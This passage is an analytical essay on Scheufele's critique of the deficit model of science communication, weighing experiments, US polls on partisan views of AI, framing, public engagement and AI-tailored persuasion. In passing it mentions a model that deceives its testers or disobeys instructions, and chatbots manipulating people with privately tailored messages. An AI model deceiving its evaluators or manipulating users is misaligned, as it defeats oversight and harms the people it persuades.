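Experiments give better evidence than surveys on whether information changes people's views, and Pennycook and colleagues cite several in which it did. Teaching people the science behind genetically modified food made their attitudes toward it more positive, and teaching the science of climate change had a similar effect on views of climate change. In another experiment, telling people how far climate scientists agree increased acceptance of climate change among both liberals and conservatives.

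Information can also move people away from the science. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by van der Linden in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made viewers less likely to believe that scientists agree about warming. The effect was similar for liberals and conservatives. If people held their beliefs as firmly as the strong thesis implies, such videos would do little harm.

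Conspiracy theories are a severe test, because believers have usually heard the official account and rejected it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Most participants went on believing the theory to some degree, but the result counts against the view that argument cannot change committed believers' minds. It also suggests why leaflets do worse, since a leaflet cannot address the particular evidence each reader finds convincing.

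The study that Scheufele cites with approval in his 2026 slides suggests the same. *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the United States* (Pfänder, Kerzreho and Mercier, 2025) reports four online studies with 782 participants, about half of whom were recruited because they were sceptical of vaccines. Participants answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, then saw the scientifically accepted answers and said whether they accepted them. They got 65.8 percent of the questions right and accepted 95.1 percent of the scientific answers.

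One of the four studies used obscure recent findings, such as the electric charge of the Higgs boson. Participants chose the right answer out of three only 36 percent of the time, little better than guessing, yet they accepted 91 percent of the answers. Vaccine sceptics often said they had checked the facts for themselves, but in the study of recent findings, participants opened an average of 1.36 of the 20 links offered.

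Pfänder and colleagues see this as support for motivated reasoning. People who say they distrust science accept nearly all of it, so they must have special reasons for rejecting a few conclusions. That inference is fair, and it supports Scheufele's argument. But the same result shows that the deficit model works well when nobody has a stake in the answer, because participants accepted what a researcher told them about something they did not know.

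Pfänder's participants had just read the correct answer, and the samples were not representative, so the figure of 95.1 percent is not the share of Americans who already believe basic science. In a national survey of more than 1,000 people, Hamilton (2025) found that between 40 and 75 percent agreed with basic scientific facts, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and many others were unsure. His survey mixed these facts with conspiracy claims. The two results probably differ because people accept more when someone tells them plainly what scientists have found.

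### Scheufele's replies

One reply, already given in the July 2026 interview, is that knowing is different from acting. A smoker can know that smoking causes cancer and still smoke. But this reply is hard to reconcile with the other half of Scheufele's statement, because motivated reasoning explains why people reject facts, whereas people who fail to act on what they know have accepted the facts. And beliefs do sometimes affect actions. In van der Linden's experiment, people who had watched the conspiracy video were also less likely to sign a petition to reduce global warming.

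A better reply draws on *Science audiences, misinformation, and fake news* (Scheufele and Krause, 2019), which distinguishes uninformed people, who have no answer to a question, from misinformed people, who believe a wrong one. The deficit model suits the uninformed much better, because the misinformed have a belief to give up. Science quizzes usually blur the difference, because a wrong answer and a "don't know" both count as not correct. Most of Pfänder's participants who answered wrongly about the Higgs boson were presumably guessing, so their readiness to accept the right answer is little evidence of how a convinced opponent of vaccines would respond. Costello's participants, however, were misinformed in this sense, and evidence still shifted their beliefs. The distinction therefore shows only that correcting people is harder than informing them.

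Scheufele's best reply, which follows from premise 1, is that believing a fact is different from holding a view about policy. Pennycook, Weisberg, Costello and Pfänder all mainly measured whether people accept factual claims, and we would expect people who know more science to accept more of it. The National Academies say it is unclear whether accepting the scientific consensus on climate change changes support for particular policies.

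Research on attitudes to technologies gives this reply some support. Allum and colleagues review a British study by Evans and Durant in which people who knew more science were more favourable to science in general but less favourable to research on human embryos. In another study they review, people with more knowledge were more likely to either strongly support or strongly oppose agricultural biotechnology. Knowledge may have helped these people work out what their values implied, which would make their opinions firmer without bringing them closer together.

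The evidence therefore contradicts the strong thesis and supports the weak one. Information changes factual beliefs, often across party lines, so premise 3 is too pessimistic about them. It is more accurate about attitudes to particular technologies, where knowledge has a small average effect whose direction can depend on the moral question involved. Scheufele's own advice in the interview, that communicators "can't just put facts in front of people", requires only the weak thesis. His claim that research has thoroughly discredited the deficit model is stronger than the evidence supports.

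## What the argument implies for communicating about AI

Premise 4 is that communicators should connect facts to the audience's values and hold two-way discussions with the public. Scheufele extends at least the advice about two-way discussions to AI. In his 2026 slides, he lists AI among the wicked problems, beside brain organoids (small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory). He says much less about how to explain the risks of AI, so readers have to infer that advice from his argument. It also matters whether AI divides people by their values, since Kahan thinks most technologies never do.

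### Does AI divide people by their values?

Premise 1 fits AI well. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents still split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and no test of an AI system can settle that question.

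Premise 2 has less support. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 US adults that Scheufele and four colleagues conducted in October 2025. In the survey, 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47.0 percent of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. The share was also nearly the same among people who had not gone beyond high school (48.3 percent) and those with a four-year degree (48.1 percent). If ignorance caused the worry, less educated people should probably have worried more, although years of schooling are a poor measure of what someone knows about AI.

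Opinions of the benefits varied more. The share who expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society rose from 20.8 percent in the least educated group to 27.8 percent in the most educated, and from 18.0 percent among people with low deference to science as an institution to 36.6 percent among those with high deference. This comparison may overstate how much deference matters relative to schooling, because the measure of deference includes confidence that science and technology benefit society, and people who believe that about technology in general will tend to believe it about AI. Perceived risk differed little by deference, at 52.9 percent in the low group and 48.4 percent in the high group.

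Other researchers also found little party division in 2025. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Americans thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists, mainly because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences. But their views of AI scientists were less polarized. Dror Walter, who led the study, said AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet".

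Later polls suggest this may be changing. The table shows the Wisconsin result alongside four others, in order of fieldwork date: Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), an early summer poll by YouGov (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

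| Fieldwork | View of AI | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about its use in daily life | 51 | 50 |
| October 2025 | Very or extremely risky for society | 48.7 | 47.0 |
| May–June 2026 | Advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 |
| September 2026 | Its risks are very serious | 53 | 29 |
| September 2026 | Developing too quickly | 76 | 54 |

Only the two questions about speed are close enough to compare. The gap between the parties was 5 points in early summer and 22 points in September. Different organisations ran those two polls, so some of the increase may come from differences in method. But the parties' opinions of AI companies have also diverged. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans rated these companies about equally in 2024, and that Democrats have since become more hostile and Republicans more favourable.

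Similarly, party identity began to matter for stem cell research after the 2004 presidential candidates took opposite sides. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Republican voters may be following him, or they may already have cared more about China.

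The partisan division over AI is still slight. About eight in ten Americans want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and AP-NORC found similar shares in both parties. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a 2026 Annenberg survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to control AI, with nearly equal proportions across the parties. In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues wrote in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that AI had not yet become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies.

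The pollsters did not measure whether the gap between the parties grows as people learn more about AI (*d* in the earlier equation). Scheufele's argument may describe AI as well as it describes climate change, but nobody has shown that yet.

### Teaching what experts dispute

The deficit model depends on experts agreeing about what to teach, as doctors do about antibiotics. Experts disagree about the gravest risks of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. Researchers testing the public's knowledge of this risk would not know which view to mark as correct.

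People on both sides of the debate about AI can still think in terms of a deficit, expecting information to win the public over. A developer may believe that people fear AI because they do not understand it and will accept it once they do, while a campaigner may believe that people are calm only because they do not understand the dangers.

Survey evidence weakens the developer's version. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that public opinion of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI became much more familiar. Some objections also don't stem from a lack of information about benefits. In the Wisconsin survey, about 27 percent of respondents agreed that it is wrong to create AI "regardless of the potential benefits". Information about medical breakthroughs is unlikely to persuade people who hold that view.

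The campaigner's version has a different problem. If 63 percent of Americans already think AI could destroy humanity, ignorance of the danger cannot be the main reason many of them oppose a slowdown. Some probably think the danger is unlikely, and others worry more about China. Campaigners could argue with the first group about probabilities and with the second about priorities, but they would not be filling a gap in knowledge.

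Plain information is still useful where experts agree, as they do that language models sometimes invent facts. Eom and colleagues found that 18 percent of Americans agreed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and another 31 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. Those people could be harmed by trusting what a chatbot tells them about a medicine, and a short explanation might prevent that.

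When a question is unsettled, Scheufele recommends that scientists openly explain how researchers produce, test and revise their findings, rather than vouch for any single one. In his July 2026 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, he says that during the pandemic scientists corrected false claims with findings they were not sure of themselves, which left them vulnerable to criticism when the evidence changed. In his slides, he also cites a cautionary example from 2010, when NASA announced a bacterium that would "alter biology textbooks" and some other scientists had doubts from the start.

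This is good advice for results that others can check, such as how often a model disobeys instructions in a test. It is less helpful for forecasts about systems that do not exist yet, because nobody can test those forecasts in time to revise them. A scientist asked about such systems can report the range of expert opinion and the reasons for it, but can't point to a reliable method that will settle the matter.

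### Changing the frame or changing the argument

Scheufele's main practical advice concerns framing, which he defines in the interview as "not what information we present, but how we present it". His slides compare science to an ambiguous figure that people see differently depending on what surrounds it. He advises communicators to choose frames that suit the audience's values rather than their own. For example, he says American conservatives increasingly talk about "energy independence" and "global competitiveness" instead of climate change, and that both ways of talking lead to identical policy outcomes.

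Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar's 2016 paper, *The End of Framing as We Know It*, defended a strict definition of framing, in which two frames must carry the same information. In the classic case, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group read that a programme would save 200 of them, and another that 400 would die. Both statements describe the same result, so any difference in people's choices must come from the wording.

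"Energy independence" fails this test. A wind farm can reduce both fuel imports and carbon emissions, but these are separate effects, and a person could believe in one and not the other. A speaker who switches from climate to imports gives a different reason for the wind farm. The two reasons can also support different policies. A country with plenty of coal could become independent by burning more of it, which would worsen climate change.

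The same thing could happen with AI. A developer can say that a model refused 95 out of 100 dangerous requests or that it complied with five, and these are two frames for the same fact. A campaigner who wants strict safety testing might instead tell Republicans that testing will help America compete with China, since Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans care more than Democrats about competition. But if the testing delays new models, listeners who accept that competition comes first have a good reason to oppose it, and the campaigner would have strengthened that belief.

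Communicators have less need to tailor messages about AI to each party than messages about climate change. Scheufele recommends appealing to shared values rather than to "tribal identities", and human control and the protection of workers are already popular with both parties. Communicators should still discuss the science, because respondents in the Wisconsin survey wanted 57 percent of future debate about AI policy to focus on science and 42 percent on the public's values.

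Critics of framing may call it manipulation, because a speaker who picks a reason for its effect on the listener may be hiding her own reason. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes a similar complaint about an AI survey by Blue Rose Research. The firm presented the survey as a neutral picture of public opinion, but the last slide revealed that the purpose was to find the AI rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats".

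Nisbet and Scheufele replied in their 2009 article that nobody can present information without some frame. A scientist makes a choice whether she leads with the risks of AI or the benefits. This is true, but some choices are still dishonest. It is fair to tell a farmer truthfully that a turbine will earn him rent, even if the speaker cares more about the climate. It would be unfair to let him think that rent was the speaker's only interest. A practical test is whether the speaker would mind if the farmer heard what she tells everyone else.

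Scheufele has not settled how advocacy differs from effective science communication. In his slides, he asks the audience where the distinction lies, "if there is one", and whether there is a line scientists should not cross. Premise 1 provides a partial answer. A scientist who argues that a model deceives its testers too often to be released has gone beyond her expertise, like a geneticist who sets the threshold for embryo editing, and she should say so.

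### Two experiments on messages about AI

The first of two recent studies, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus indirectly increased their support for AI research. The message made people think that more scientists agreed. This belief was associated with more favourable opinions of AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support. The indirect effect does not prove that people who saw the message ended up more supportive overall than people who did not.

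Plain information seems to have helped somewhat without appealing to the audience's politics, as with the similar message about climate change. But the messages were about using AI for socially good purposes. A communicator could not honestly use the same method to discuss whether AI will escape human control, because experts disagree about that.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) tested framing more directly in a German study, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. They gave 862 people a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk, and it described the chatbot as warm and human, as precise and machine-like, or in neutral terms.

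With the neutral description, readers of the progress version trusted AI more, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The difference disappeared with both the machine-like and human descriptions, though the evidence for the human one is weaker. So the frame affected trust only when the article gave readers little else on which to base it.

In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again in a progress or a risk version, and then talked to a chatbot about devices that connect the brain to a computer. The frame had no direct effect on how they rated the chatbot, but the progress version made them slightly less afraid, and people who were less afraid rated the chatbot slightly higher. Giving the chatbot a human name, a face and a warm manner made people feel a stronger personal connection with it but did not make them trust it more overall.

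The study gives communicators little reason to expect much from framing, but it does not test Scheufele's advice. The progress and risk articles contained different claims, so they were not frames in the strict sense. The researchers also did not match either article to the readers' values, and they measured trust in AI as a source of information rather than opinions about its dangers or about policy. Neither team settled whether a message about AI works better when it appeals to what a particular audience cares about.

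### Who takes part in public engagement

The other half of premise 4 is public engagement, meaning organised two-way discussion between experts and citizens. It suits AI in one respect, because citizens can discuss how much risk to accept before experts agree on how large the risk is. In 2021 Scheufele and three colleagues reviewed the evidence for engagement in *What we know about effective public engagement on CRISPR and beyond*. They were less enthusiastic than the many scientists who call for engagement on gene editing, and thought those scientists often did not know what the discussions should achieve, which formats work, or how the results should reach decision-makers.

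They also doubted whether participants resemble the public. An open meeting tends to attract people who already follow science and have a free evening, which could mislead an organiser about public opinion. Going by the Wisconsin figures, if four out of five people at a meeting about AI had high deference to science and the rest had low deference, about 33 percent of the room would expect large benefits from AI, compared with 25.5 percent of the public. If most of them were over 65, the meeting would also understate public worry, since 44.1 percent of that age group see high risk, compared with 57.4 percent of people aged 18 to 25.

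Organisers can reduce the problem by inviting people at random and paying them for their time, though many will still refuse. Scheufele's own remedy in the interview is to go to communities that have little contact with science and discuss their concerns. That takes longer than holding a public meeting and reaches few people at a time.

The doubt about whether public discussions influence decisions is more serious for AI than for gene editing. A clinic that wants to edit embryos usually needs permission from a regulator, who can read a citizens' report before deciding. Private companies make many of the important choices about AI, including what to build and when to release it, and they can ignore such a report unless a law requires them to consider it. A company might also organise discussions to win acceptance for a product it has already decided to release, which would repeat the deficit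 model in a different format.

### Messages written for one person

Scheufele's strongest warning about AI is about its use in persuasion. He tells the European Science-Media Hub that AI can phrase content to suit each person's preferences in real time, and that people respond better to messages that seem written for them. This could help in an emergency, when a warning has to reach people quickly. But he thinks commercial or political use would take manipulation, already a serious problem, "to 15 on a 10-point scale".

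The technique Scheufele fears is similar to the one he recommends, since both fit a message to what the listener cares about, but the one he recommends is easier to check. Journalists can compare what a campaigner tells farmers with what she tells students. If a chatbot privately gives each of a million people a different reason, nobody hears enough of the reasons to notice that they conflict.

Some evidence indicates that tailoring adds less than Scheufele suggests. Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Engagement With Complex Information*, summarise an experiment by Xi and colleagues on genetically modified food in China. Conversations with an AI system improved people's attitudes to the food, but tailoring added to the effect only when the system used both demographic details and the person's view of the risks. Even then, it worked mainly on people who already viewed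 the risks positively. This is one experiment on one subject, and later systems may have far more information about the people they talk to.

Scheufele thinks that only regulation can deal with the problem, and he rejects the idea that parents should protect their children from products designed to exploit their weaknesses. His clients include DeepMind, so one would not expect him to take this position out of commercial interest. Warning users is a possible alternative, but warnings can also make people less receptive to accurate information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot trying to correct people's misconceptions was 28 percent less persuasive when they were told it was biased against their party.
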